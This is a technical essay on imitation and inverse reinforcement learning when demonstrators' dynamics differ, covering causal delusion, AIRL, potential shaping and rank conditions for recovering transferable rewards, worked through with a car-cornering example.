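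The inconsistency comes from leaving the dynamics out of the Q-function, so a direct repair is to make the friction θ an input and fit Q(s,a,θ). If θ stays constant during a lap, it can be treated as part of the state, and all the laps then come from one decision process with dynamics P(s′|s,a,θ). The fit no longer averages drivers with different tyres, and each Bellman equation uses next states from the right car. With enough data, the estimated leads converge to 1.65 for the grippy car and −1.5 for the worn one.

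The repair is guaranteed only for the dynamics in the data. For a third car, the correct lead is 2 − 7p, where p is its chance of spinning on a fast bend. If the input were p, a straight line through the two known leads would be right for every car. If the input is friction, the line is right only if p changes linearly with friction, which laps from two cars cannot establish. On a longer road, the value of the next state also changes with the tyres, so the lead would no longer be linear even in p. A neural network will return a Q-value for any friction, but away from the demonstrated frictions that value depends on the network's design as much as on the experts. A learner that has the reward and knows p can calculate the lead directly. The labelled laps may contain more information than the conditioned Q-function uses, since Villin and colleagues note that sufficiently different dynamics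 can make it possible to recover a transferable reward.

### Inferring the tyres from recent driving

Often nobody has recorded the friction. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who slow down for ice they can't see because they have heard the weather forecast. If a self-driving car is trained on their records without the forecast, its data contain two different speeds for roads that look the same. The obvious remedy is to give the learner its recent history, because how the car has responded so far is evidence about the surface.

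But the history also contains the learner's own actions, and this causes an error that Vuorio and colleagues, following earlier work, call causal delusion. In the demonstrations, a driver's speed is evidence about ice because the driver knew the forecast. A learner that makes the same inference from its own speed, which is not evidence about ice, concludes that there is no ice because it is driving fast.

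The table shows the size of the effect at the second bend. It gives the probability of going fast there for a learner that initially considers the two cars equally likely and knows how each driver behaves.

| At the first bend | Own choice counted as evidence | Only the car's response counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, clean exit | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Fast, spin | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Slow | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The middle column shows what a likelihood fit to the pool converges to. Neither car spins at low speed, so driving slowly gives no information about the tyres, but this learner treats its own slow driving as evidence that they are worn.

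Over many such bends, the mistake can sustain itself. Suppose a learner in the worn car is almost certain that its tyres are grippy. It goes fast on 84 per cent of bends and spins on 42 per cent. Yet each bend multiplies its odds on grippy tyres by about 1.4 on average (geometric mean), because it counts its own fast driving as evidence of grip, and that evidence outweighs the spins. If it counted only the car's response, a single spin would divide those odds by ten.

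Vuorio and colleagues therefore train a model to infer the hidden variable from exploration data that the learner collects itself, where actions are chosen without privileged knowledge of that variable. The model then estimates the variable for each expert recording, and the learner clones the expert's actions with that estimate as an additional input. They also prove that expert recordings alone can suffice, but only if there are infinitely many, each infinitely long and containing every state and action infinitely often. They report that the method using exploration data outperformed naive cloning and inverse reinforcement learning on several control problems.

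Letting the learner practice in the environment is another solution. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) compared learners in a game with five levers, where only the expert knows which lever is right. A learner trained only on recordings either matched the expert or picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. A small change in the noise could determine which of these happened. A learner that correctly accounted for its own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

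Their theorem generalises this to hidden variables that affect the transitions. If the history eventually reveals the variable, and the learner can recover from early mistakes, methods that train on the learner's own behaviour can match the expert's average reward in the long run. Methods that train only on recordings have no such guarantee. The second condition would fail if a car crashed into a wall the first time it spun. Their tests on simulated robots hid a target speed and did not change the dynamics, so they support the account of delusion more than any claim about friction. In those tests, adding five steps of history made behavioural cloning worse. An offline Q-function fitted by likelihood is vulnerable to the same error, because fitting it without its penalty is behavioural cloning.

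### Other imitators average too

The derivation of the average driver doesn't depend on using a Q-function. A policy network fitted to the same pool by maximum likelihood also goes fast with probability 0.51. Adversarial imitation with one discriminator for all environments leads to the same weighted average without a likelihood. Its target is the experts' pooled occupancy measure, and dividing that measure by the visits to each state gives the average.

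A single policy may be unable to reach that target. In the pool, 7 per cent of laps end in a spin. A learner that goes fast on 51 per cent of laps, half of them in each car, spins on 14 per cent, because it goes fast just as often on worn tyres as on grippy ones. Changing how often it goes fast can make it match the pool's spins or its fast exits, but not both.

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* also argues against matching mixed occupancy measures, because there are more unknowns than equations and so the mixture may not identify a policy. This count seems to omit that each environment has its own flow equation. If a single policy acts in all the environments, dividing its mixed occupancy by its state visits recovers the policy in every state it visits. The difficulty is that the experts' mixture comes from several policies.

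The method in that paper, RIME, takes a different route. It samples a few environments, with one expert for each, and the learner practises in all of them. For every environment i and expert j, a discriminator Dᵢⱼ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from expert j and not from the learner in environment i. The policy then minimises

Σᵢ E[maxⱼ log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s,a))],

with the average over the learner's own state-action pairs in environment i. The maximum selects, separately for each pair, the expert that the learner resembles least. The learner therefore tries to stay acceptably close to every expert instead of matching their average. It receives no input for the dynamics.

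The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots with altered gravity or mass. Each expert supplied 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The closest baseline, OMME, selects the expert that the learner least resembles once for each environment instead of at every pair. GAIL-single matches the learner in each environment to that environment's expert, GAIL-mixture uses one discriminator for everything, and behavioural cloning fits the pooled demonstrations. The table shows scores for gravity between 50 and 150 per cent of normal, with experts at both ends of that range, or at both ends and the middle. Each entry gives the mean score over the range, then the lowest.

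| Method | Hopper, two experts | Hopper, three experts | Ant, two experts | Ant, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 3,164 / 2,316 | 4,402 / 3,910 | 4,291 / 3,485 |
| OMME | 2,020 / 1,354 | 2,879 / 2,261 | 3,788 / 2,715 | 3,689 / 2,092 |
| GAIL-mixture | 1,798 / 959 | 2,905 / 2,290 | 3,614 / 2,857 | 3,882 / 3,432 |
| GAIL-single | 1,616 / 845 | 2,534 / 1,277 | 3,314 / 2,317 | 3,620 / 3,089 |
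| Behavioural cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 799 / 448 | 2,334 / 1,989 | 2,189 / 1,129 |

With two experts, RIME had a large advantage on the hopper. Adding a third expert at normal gravity removed much of that advantage, and GAIL-mixture's lowest score then almost equalled RIME's. The gap was wide again when gravity and mass varied together and there were experts only at the four extreme combinations. In that test RIME averaged 3,043 on the hopper, compared with 1,636 for GAIL-mixture and 500 for cloning. The learner also had to practise under several dynamics, since a variant that had experts from three gravities but practised only at normal gravity failed when gravity changed.

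These results show that how a learner combines experts matters, but the experts still conflict at the bend. A driver who minimises the larger of its two Jensen–Shannon divergences from the experts, the measure used in RIME's derivation, also goes fast with probability 0.51. RIME probably does well because some way of moving works tolerably for the hopper at every gravity in the range. Even so, the hopper's experts score between 3,620 and 3,818 in their own gravities, well above RIME's average. The paper's experiments included no Q-based learner, so the low scores for cloning are only indirect evidence about Q-functions. Those scores also reflect cloning's usual drift away from demonstrated states.

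Another option is to discard the demonstrations that don't suit the learner's dynamics, as *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* does, but the learner then misses whatever it could have learned from them.

### Robot arms of different weights

A more recent experiment directly tests conditioning on mixed demonstrations. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on ten simulated manipulation tasks with five robot arms weighing 4.5 to 33.5 kilograms. All the arms take the same commands for moving the gripper, but heavy and light arms carry them out differently. The method, PACE, summarises a window of recent states, actions and rewards. It also trains an internal representation to predict what happens next, so that the policy has information about the arm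 it is controlling.

Over five training runs, PACE succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts on the training arms, compared with 83 per cent for a transformer trained by behavioural cloning. The difference was greatest on the heaviest arm, the UR10e, where PACE succeeded in about 89 per cent of attempts and the transformer in about 74 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to cloning's averaging of conflicting actions. They didn't measure that averaging, but another result fits their explanation. On a heavy arm kept out of training, cloning did worse with demonstrations from three arms than from one, while PACE improved with every arm they added.

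PACE models the dynamics, but unlike the cloning baseline it also trains on data that the learner collects itself. Removing the component that predicts the next state is therefore a better test of how much modelling the dynamics helps. Without that component, PACE still exceeded 90 per cent on the lighter arms but fell to about 74 per cent on the UR10e. Task information was enough for the lighter arms, while the gain on the heavier UR10e came from modelling its dynamics.

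On four arms not used in training, PACE again reached 93 per cent. Three of the four fall within the weight range of the training arms, so this is mostly interpolation, at least in weight. A harder test left out the UR10e and used only three arms of at most 19 kilograms for training. PACE then succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts on the UR10e, compared with 60 per cent for cloning. Conditioning helped well outside the demonstrated range, but PACE's success rate was about nine percentage points lower than when training included the UR10e.

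## When a recovered reward carries over to new dynamics

Retraining helps only if the learner has separated what the driver wants from what the car does. Economic forecasting has the same problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas's 1976 critique that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a model fitted to the old rules predicts badly under a new economic policy.

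The separation isn't automatic, because many rewards can explain the same driving. Suppose the reward is 1.65 for the action "fast" and 0 for everything else, including spins. Under this reward, the soft-optimal driver of the grippy car goes fast with probability exp(1.65) / (exp(1.65) + 1) = 0.84, which matches the observed driving, and more data from that car could not rule the reward out. Retraining on it in the worn car also gives 0.84, because the reward doesn't penalize spins. The learner infers a reward and solves a second control problem, but behaves just as it would have by reusing the Q-function.

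### How a shaping term absorbs the dynamics

The 1.65 is the driver's true reward in another form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave optimal behaviour as it was. Their answer, potential shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each transition:

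r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Engineers use such terms to guide a learner towards a goal. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes a cruder bonus, which two researchers gave a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal. They did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the bonus had come from a potential, the cyclist would have lost by riding away what it gained by riding towards the goal.

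The proof takes one step. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the sum:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ as its Q-function. Subtracting Φ changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking and soft-optimal probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, multiplying the reward by a positive constant is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. For a particular task, more changes are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.

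The proof works for any P, so shaping is harmless in every car as long as Φ(s′) refers to the state the car actually reaches. The problem arises when the reward is a function of state and action only. The shaping term then has to contain an average over next states, and the average comes from the source environment:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P_source(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the target environment, the harmless version would average over P_target instead. The difference between the two is

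γ Σ [P_source(s′|s,a) − P_target(s′|s,a)] Φ(s′),

which acts as a bonus or penalty for the action itself. The expert never wanted it, but a retrained learner pursues it like any other reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this argument for dynamics without randomness.

At the bend, let the potential of each outcome equal its reward (3, 1 and −4). Let the approach have potential 1 and the state after the end have potential 0. Shaping then moves the rewards from all three outcomes to the choice of speed. Going fast earns 2.65 − 1 = 1.65 and going slow earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is the reward from the start of this section. In the worn car, this reward gives going fast the same unwanted bonus of 3.15 as IQ-Learn's rewards did, so its lead over going slow is 1.65 instead of the correct −1.5. If the learner had stored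 the same shaped reward by transition, a fast lap would earn 2 for a clean exit and −5 for a spin, which average to the correct lead of −1.5 in the worn car.

Cao and colleagues showed that for any soft-optimal policy π and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces π as the policy and v as its values. The inverse soft Bellman equation gives this reward when Q(s,a) is written as τ log π(a|s) + v(s). The reward therefore has one free number per state, v(s), which demonstrations under a single set of dynamics don't determine.

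### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues proposed to remove this freedom by letting the reward depend only on the state, which leaves nowhere to store an average over an action's outcomes. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), alternates between a policy and a discriminator as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / [exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)].

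Here π is the learner's current policy, and training adjusts f so that D separates the expert's transitions from the learner's as well as possible. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises f plus the usual entropy bonus.

Once the policy matches the expert's, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In GAIL no usable reward remains at that point. In AIRL, an output of one half means that exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. At temperature 1 this is Q(s,a) − V(s), known as the advantage. If f may be any function of state and action, the grippy driver's laps give −0.18 for fast and −1.83 for slow. The difference is 1.65 again, so this unrestricted version of AIRL transfers no better than the Q-function. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

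f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The learner keeps g as its reward and discards h, which is meant to absorb any shaping. In a deterministic environment, the advantage for a state-only reward is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as the learned function, so g = r and h = V is one solution. Fu and colleagues prove that it is the only solution, up to constants, if the environment also meets the condition below.

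"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls a recovered reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Its first theorem shows that the recovered reward is disentangled for all dynamics if three conditions hold. Both rewards must depend only on the state, the recovered reward must reproduce the expert's policy in the source environment, and the source dynamics must be decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states.

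The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q-functions that differ only by a number c(s) in each state. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

r̂(s) − r(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) c(s′) − c(s).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of c(s′) must be the same for all actions. If every action leads to exactly one state, all the states within one step of s must have the same c. Because the links connect all the states, c is then constant throughout the environment. The two rewards therefore differ by a constant, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

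A second theorem proves the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state. The proof uses an example with three states. From the start state, action a leads to a state worth +1 and action b to a state worth −1, and both lead back to the start. Moving these rewards from the states to the actions leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if a and b then swap destinations, a learner with the action rewards keeps choosing a and so keeps returning to the state worth −1.

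This second theorem is slightly too strong as stated, because Ng, Harada and Russell's shaped rewards depend on the next state and still give the right policy under all dynamics. The theorem does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action, and there is a shorter argument for it. Suppose all actions have the same effect. If the true reward depends only on the state, all actions are equally good, so any reward that favours one of them leads to a different policy.

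### One equation for three unknowns

A state-only reward can't pay 1.65 for the action "fast", so the restriction excludes the reward that failed. Let x be the reward for a fast exit, y for a slow exit and z for a spin. The grippy driver's choices determine only the lead of fast over slow:

0.95x + 0.05z − y = 1.65.

The true values 3, 1 and −4 satisfy this equation, but so do infinitely many others, even after we set y = 1 to remove the harmless constant.

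| Reward for a spin (z) | Reward for a fast exit (x) | Probability of going fast, grippy car | Probability of going fast, worn car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 3.32 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| −4 (true) | 3 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 2.65 | 2.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In a car that spins with probability p on a fast bend, the lead is 1.65 − (p − 0.05)(x − z), where x − z is the difference in reward between a clean fast exit and a spin. The learner has to know this difference to drive any car but the grippy one, but the expert's laps in the grippy car are compatible with every value of it.

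The proof of the first theorem fails at the step concluding that all states within one step have the same c. With random outcomes, only the averages have to match, so here 0.95c(fast exit) + 0.05c(spin) = c(slow exit). The values 1, −19 and 0 satisfy this without being equal. A learner can therefore raise the reward for a fast exit by 1 and lower the reward for a spin by 19 without changing any probability in the grippy car. In the worn car, the same change lowers the lead by 9.

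The problem remains when the episode is longer. Suppose each exit leads back to the bend after a pause whose length the driver can't influence. All four states are then linked and every stated condition of the theorem holds, but the learner can still trade fast exits against spins in the same ratio.

Training AIRL's discriminator adds to the problem, because in this example it leads towards one of the wrong rewards. For D to equal one half after every fast lap, f must be −0.18 whether the car exits cleanly or spins, so h must be the same for both outcomes. There is no choice left to make at the outcomes themselves, so f is 0 there, and if h is 0 after the end, g must equal h. The ideal discriminator therefore gives a spin the same reward as a clean exit, as in the last row of the table. Fu and colleagues describe f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. With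 the true reward and values, f would be 7 higher after a clean exit than after a spin, but further training would remove that difference as an error.

### What the actions must distinguish

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for a single soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward. Look for functions of the state whose average over next states is the same for every action, and do this in all states at once. If only constants qualify, the policy and the dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. Otherwise they don't. (*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) arrives at an equivalent condition for two experts in different environments.)

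They also point out that Fu and colleagues never state exactly what role actions play, and that on some readings decomposability isn't enough. In an environment with only one action, for example, all the states may be linked, but the expert has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward.

Links are enough in two cases. Either the dynamics are deterministic, or each state offers at least as many actions, with linearly independent outcome probabilities, as it has possible next states. The bend has three outcomes and two actions, so it falls one action short. Suppose the driver can also go flat out, which again ends in a fast exit or a spin, but with a 20 per cent chance of spinning. The true lead of flat out over slow is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) − 1 = 0.6. Subtracting this equation from the one for going fast gives

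0.15(x − z) = 1.65 − 0.6 = 1.05,

so x − z = 7. With that number the learner predicts the right behaviour for the worn car, and for a car with any other chance of spinning. This works only because a soft-optimal driver sometimes goes flat out although it isn't the best choice.

It also requires actions whose effects differ enough. If going flat out raised the chance of a spin only from 5 to 6 per cent, the learner would have to divide by 0.01 instead of 0.15, and an error of 0.02 in the difference between the leads would shift x − z by 2. Cao and colleagues note more generally that a reward can be identifiable in theory while small errors in the estimated policy or dynamics still distort it badly.

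Random outcomes therefore don't in themselves prevent the true reward from being recovered. In 2017 Fu and colleagues ran AIRL on small artificial problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices, and the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. Such a problem provides 48 comparisons between actions, which is usually enough to determine the 15 unknown differences between states.

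Which states can follow which also matters. On a circuit that strictly alternates between bends and exits, adding c to the reward of every bend and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every exit doesn't change any of the driver's decisions, however many actions are available.

### The rank of the transition matrix

Two papers from 2024 replace decomposability with a test on a matrix. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, averaged over the expert's actions, let I be the identity matrix and let |S| be the number of states. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require that

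rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

The rank of P − I is the number of its linearly independent rows, which is at most |S| − 1 because each row sums to zero. Averaging the equation from Fu and colleagues' proof over the expert's actions gives b = (γP − I)c, where b is the difference between the two rewards. If the rank condition holds and γ approaches 1, only constants solve (P − I)c = 0, and the paper concludes that c is constant.

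But b is unknown, and nothing in the argument makes it zero. Every choice of c yields some b. The original proof restricted c by requiring each action to give the same average, and averaging over the actions removes that requirement. Cao and colleagues' environment with one action passes the rank test if every state can lead to every other, although it provides no information about the reward. The bend also passes once its exits lead back to it. It has four states and P − I has rank 3, but the size of the penalty for a spin is still undetermined.

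The test can also fail when the demonstrations determine the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the middle state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3 and the outer two lead only to themselves. All states are linked but the rank is only 1, so they conclude that AIRL can't recover a disentangled reward there. But suppose the probabilities of 1/3 come from an expert who stays, goes left and goes right equally often, and each action always succeeds. Then all three states must have the same c, and the reward is determined up to a constant. The matrix P doesn't show which action led where, so no test on P alone can distinguish this case from one in which a single action leads to a random state.

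Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the rank condition holds when P is unknown. They treat each row as a random draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of distributing probability over the next states equally likely. They study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Each singular value of zero lowers the rank by one, and a value near zero means the matrix is close to losing a rank. One singular value is exactly zero and, when the number of states is large, the others all lie within |S|^(−1/4) of 1 with high probability, a distance of about 0.14 for 2,500 states. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave results consistent with this. The result also holds with a limited number of obstacles, which put zeros into some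 rows, although in a simulated maze the singular values moved further from 1 as the barrier became wider.

This is good evidence that large random matrices pass the test by a wide margin. It is weaker evidence about cars, because a flat Dirichlet draw lets the car reach any position from any other in one step, while real dynamics mostly lead to nearby states. Passing the test also doesn't settle whether the reward transfers, for the reasons above. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou infer that transfer fails because of the training algorithm's variance, not AIRL's design. The variance may well contribute, but their theorem doesn't rule out the design as a cause.

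In the earlier paper, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also fault the training algorithm, but for a different reason. By their derivation, soft actor-critic, which rewards unpredictability, leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the expert's policy and hence on the source dynamics. They assume that the expert ignores the bonus for unpredictability while the learner counts it. If both count it, as Fu and colleagues assume, the extra term cancels, so the result is better read as a warning against assuming the wrong kind of expert.

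### When actions have costs of their own

Fuel consumption and passenger comfort depend on the driver's actions as well as on where the car ends up. If the true reward includes either, a state-only reward can't be disentangled, meaning that it can't give the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. If all actions led to the same next state, for example, a driver who cares about fuel would still prefer the gentlest one, whereas a learner with a state-only reward would be indifferent. Restricting the learned reward to states therefore rules out the true reward as well as shaping.

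A recovered reward can fit the expert's choices perfectly and still be wrong. In the example of the driver with three actions, if discomfort also lowers the reward for going flat out by 0.6, the lead of flat out over slow falls from 0.6 to 0. A learner that assumes a state-only reward then calculates 0.15(x − z) = 1.65, so it gets x − z = 11 instead of 7. This reward explains every choice in the grippy car, but it attributes the effect of discomfort to fear of spinning. In the worn car, the learner therefore puts the lead of fast over slow at −3.3, when the correct value is −1.5.

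With more actions or states, the error may become visible. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only explanation exists only if a single set of state values accounts for the differences between all actions in all states. This condition usually gives far more equations than unknowns. If no exact solution exists, they suggest a least-squares fit, which in a sense minimizes how much the reward depends on the action.

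If the reward can depend on actions, the original problem returns, because a reward of 1.65 for speed alone again fits the grippy driver's laps. Cao and colleagues found an exception for tasks in which the expert has a fixed number of decisions left, the reward doesn't change over time, and the learner knows what the final state is worth. At the last decision, the value of what follows is known, so the expert's choices reveal the immediate rewards up to one unknown number per state. Earlier choices depend on those numbers and can therefore reveal them. If the expert can reach every state and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states, the expert's choices determine even an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

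Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider the state-only assumption too strict and try to do without it in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. Their method, DARL, compresses the state and the action separately and computes the reward from the two compressed descriptions. Training penalises any information in these descriptions that helps to predict the next state, since a reward can't absorb the dynamics without such information. At the bend, however, the choice of speed largely determines the exit. A description that contained no information about the exit couldn't distinguish fast from slow, so removing the shaping would also stop the reward from reflecting the extra fuel used at high speed. DARL balances the penalty against the accuracy of the discriminator, and this balance determines how much of the true reward's dependence on actions remains.

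Luo and colleagues also identify a difficulty that remains even if the demonstrations determine the reward. An adversarial method trains its discriminator against a policy that keeps improving, so by the end the discriminator may no longer detect the kind of bad driving it was trained on at the start. A learner that retrains from scratch starts out driving that way, so it can receive misleading rewards. AIRL reduces the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the policies of the previous 20 iterations, while DARL builds its reward from an ensemble of discriminators saved during training.

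## Recovering a reward from experts in several environments

Laps from a second car remove the ambiguity at the bend. Let x, y and z again be the rewards for a fast exit, a slow exit and a spin. The grippy car's driver gives one equation for them, and the worn car's driver, for whom going fast has a lead of −1.5, gives another:

0.95x + 0.05z − y = 1.65

0.5x + 0.5z − y = −1.5.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.45(x − z) = 3.15, so x − z = 7. Substituting this into either equation gives x − y = 2. Setting y = 1 to fix the harmless constant recovers the true rewards, x = 3, y = 1 and z = −4.

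The disagreement between the two drivers made a single Q-function wrong for both, but it also supplies the second equation. Pooling the laps averages the disagreement away. To use the disagreement, the learner needs information about which car produced each lap and how often each car spins.

### Predicting a third car

Suppose a third car spins on 20 per cent of fast bends. Under the recovered reward, going fast has a lead of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) − 1 = 0.6, so the driver should go fast with probability 0.65. A Q-function that takes the chance of a spin as an input could predict this too, but the reward can also be used for cars that differ in other ways. For example, if a car with bald tyres spins on 80 per cent of fast bends and 40 per cent of slow ones, the lead is −1.6 and the driver should go fast with probability 0.17.

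These predictions assume that the driver cares only about how the car leaves the bend. Let the driver also have an unknown taste for speed, worth u whenever the driver chooses to go fast. This adds u to the left side of both equations. Subtraction removes it, so x − z is still 7, but the laps now determine only the sum u + (x − y) = 2. In any car that spins with probability p when it goes fast and never when it goes slow, the lead is

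u + (x − y) − p(x − z) = 2 − 7p.

The third car's driver therefore still goes fast with probability 0.65, whatever u is, but the prediction for bald tyres depends on u. A driver with u = 2 who is indifferent between fast and slow exits behaves exactly like the original driver in the first three cars, but goes fast on bald tyres with probability 0.31 instead of 0.17. In the first three cars, slow driving always ends in a slow exit, so the drivers' behaviour can't distinguish the taste for speed from the dislike of slow exits.

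### The condition for two experts

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. For expert i, with policy πᵢ, dynamics Pᵢ and discount factor γᵢ, the inverse soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = τ log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − γᵢ Σ Pᵢ(s′|s,a) vᵢ(s′).

One expert leaves the value vᵢ(s) of every state free. Two experts with the same reward must give the same r(s,a), so their two expressions are equal for every state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, this makes |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. Enough of the equations have to be independent, and Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if they are. In symbols, the equation

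w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is a potential shaping term for one of the two environments. The condition therefore requires that no change except a constant goes unnoticed in both environments.

Under this condition, the theorem implies that either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, or no reward explains them both. The learner can use the second outcome to check its assumptions, because there are usually more equations than unknowns. At the bend, the first two cars give just enough equations for a state-only reward, and the third gives one extra. If the third driver went fast on 84 per cent of laps instead of 65, no single state-only reward could explain all three drivers.

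*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let Pᵢᵃ be the matrix of transition probabilities in environment i, and write the blocks

[ I − γ₁P₁ᵃ   I − γ₂P₂ᵃ ]

under one another for all actions. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix has one column for each unknown value, and the constant always costs one dimension. For three experts the corresponding number is 3|S| − 1. Unlike the rank tests on transitions averaged over the expert's actions, this one keeps the actions apart, and it needs no assumption that the reward depends only on states.

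In 100 randomly drawn pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, as the theorem requires. The test also succeeded on a 100-cell grid where moves went astray with a weight of 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The reward recovered on the grid matched the true one up to a constant, even though the reward depended on the action. Both experiments gave the learner the experts' exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how many demonstrations a learner would need.

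Two experts in the same environment can be enough if one discounts future rewards more than the other and the matrices Pᵃ¹ − Pᵃ², Pᵃ¹ − Pᵃ³ and so on, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. The same rank condition allows a state-only reward to be recovered from a single expert. But the learner has to know each expert's discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that with the wrong discount factors there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one that fits and is wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any fit, so extra experts can reveal that the assumed discount factors are wrong.

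### When the reward stays unknown but the prediction holds

Some rewards cannot be fully recovered, however many experts a learner observes. Suppose a driver dislikes rain. Nothing the driver does affects the weather, so the driver's choices don't reveal this dislike. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an exogenous variable, meaning one that actions don't affect, always prevents full identification of the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in the experts' environments. Other examples of exogenous variables include customer demand and stock prices.

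For driving, this rarely matters. A learner that misjudges how much the driver dislikes rain still drives correctly as long as it can't influence the rain. The paper therefore asks for something weaker, that every reward compatible with two experts gives the right policy in a particular third environment. This holds if and only if

rank(two environments) = rank(three environments) − |S|,

where each rank is that of the matrix in the corresponding test. In words, a third expert's demonstrations would add no information about the reward. The bend with an unknown taste for speed is a case in point. The grippy and worn cars fail the test for full identification, but they pass this one for the car that spins on 20 per cent of fast bends and fail it for the car with bald tyres.

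The paper tried the weaker test on a grid where wind pushes the agent. Each additional expert, up to the fourth, narrowed the set of possible rewards, and further experts did not narrow it any more. The recovered reward was still not the true one, but it produced the right policy under a new distribution of winds. The authors conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

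A second experiment used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. With 400 states, full identification requires a rank of 799, and two experts reached only 552. The pair still passed the weaker test for a third environment with much larger fluctuations. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) made all three weights identifiable. That result depends on knowing the right quantities, which may be possible for a firm's profits but not for a driver's comfort.

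### Nearly identical environments

A rank condition determines whether the reward can be recovered, but not how precisely it can be estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. With 1,000 laps from each of the two cars, the standard error of the estimated x − z is about 0.26, which is small next to the true value of 7. Suppose the worn car is replaced with one that spins on 6 per cent of fast bends, compared with 5 per cent for the grippy car. The two equations are still independent, so the rank condition still holds, but the standard error rises to 12. The learner would need about 2,000 times as many laps to regain the earlier precision.

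*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which finite data may not rule out the opposite of the true reward, even though the rank condition holds. The expert prefers one of two states, but its actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. Any effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition, but both experts are nearly optimal under the opposite reward too. In a third environment, where actions matter, a learner that retrains on that reward goes to the wrong state.

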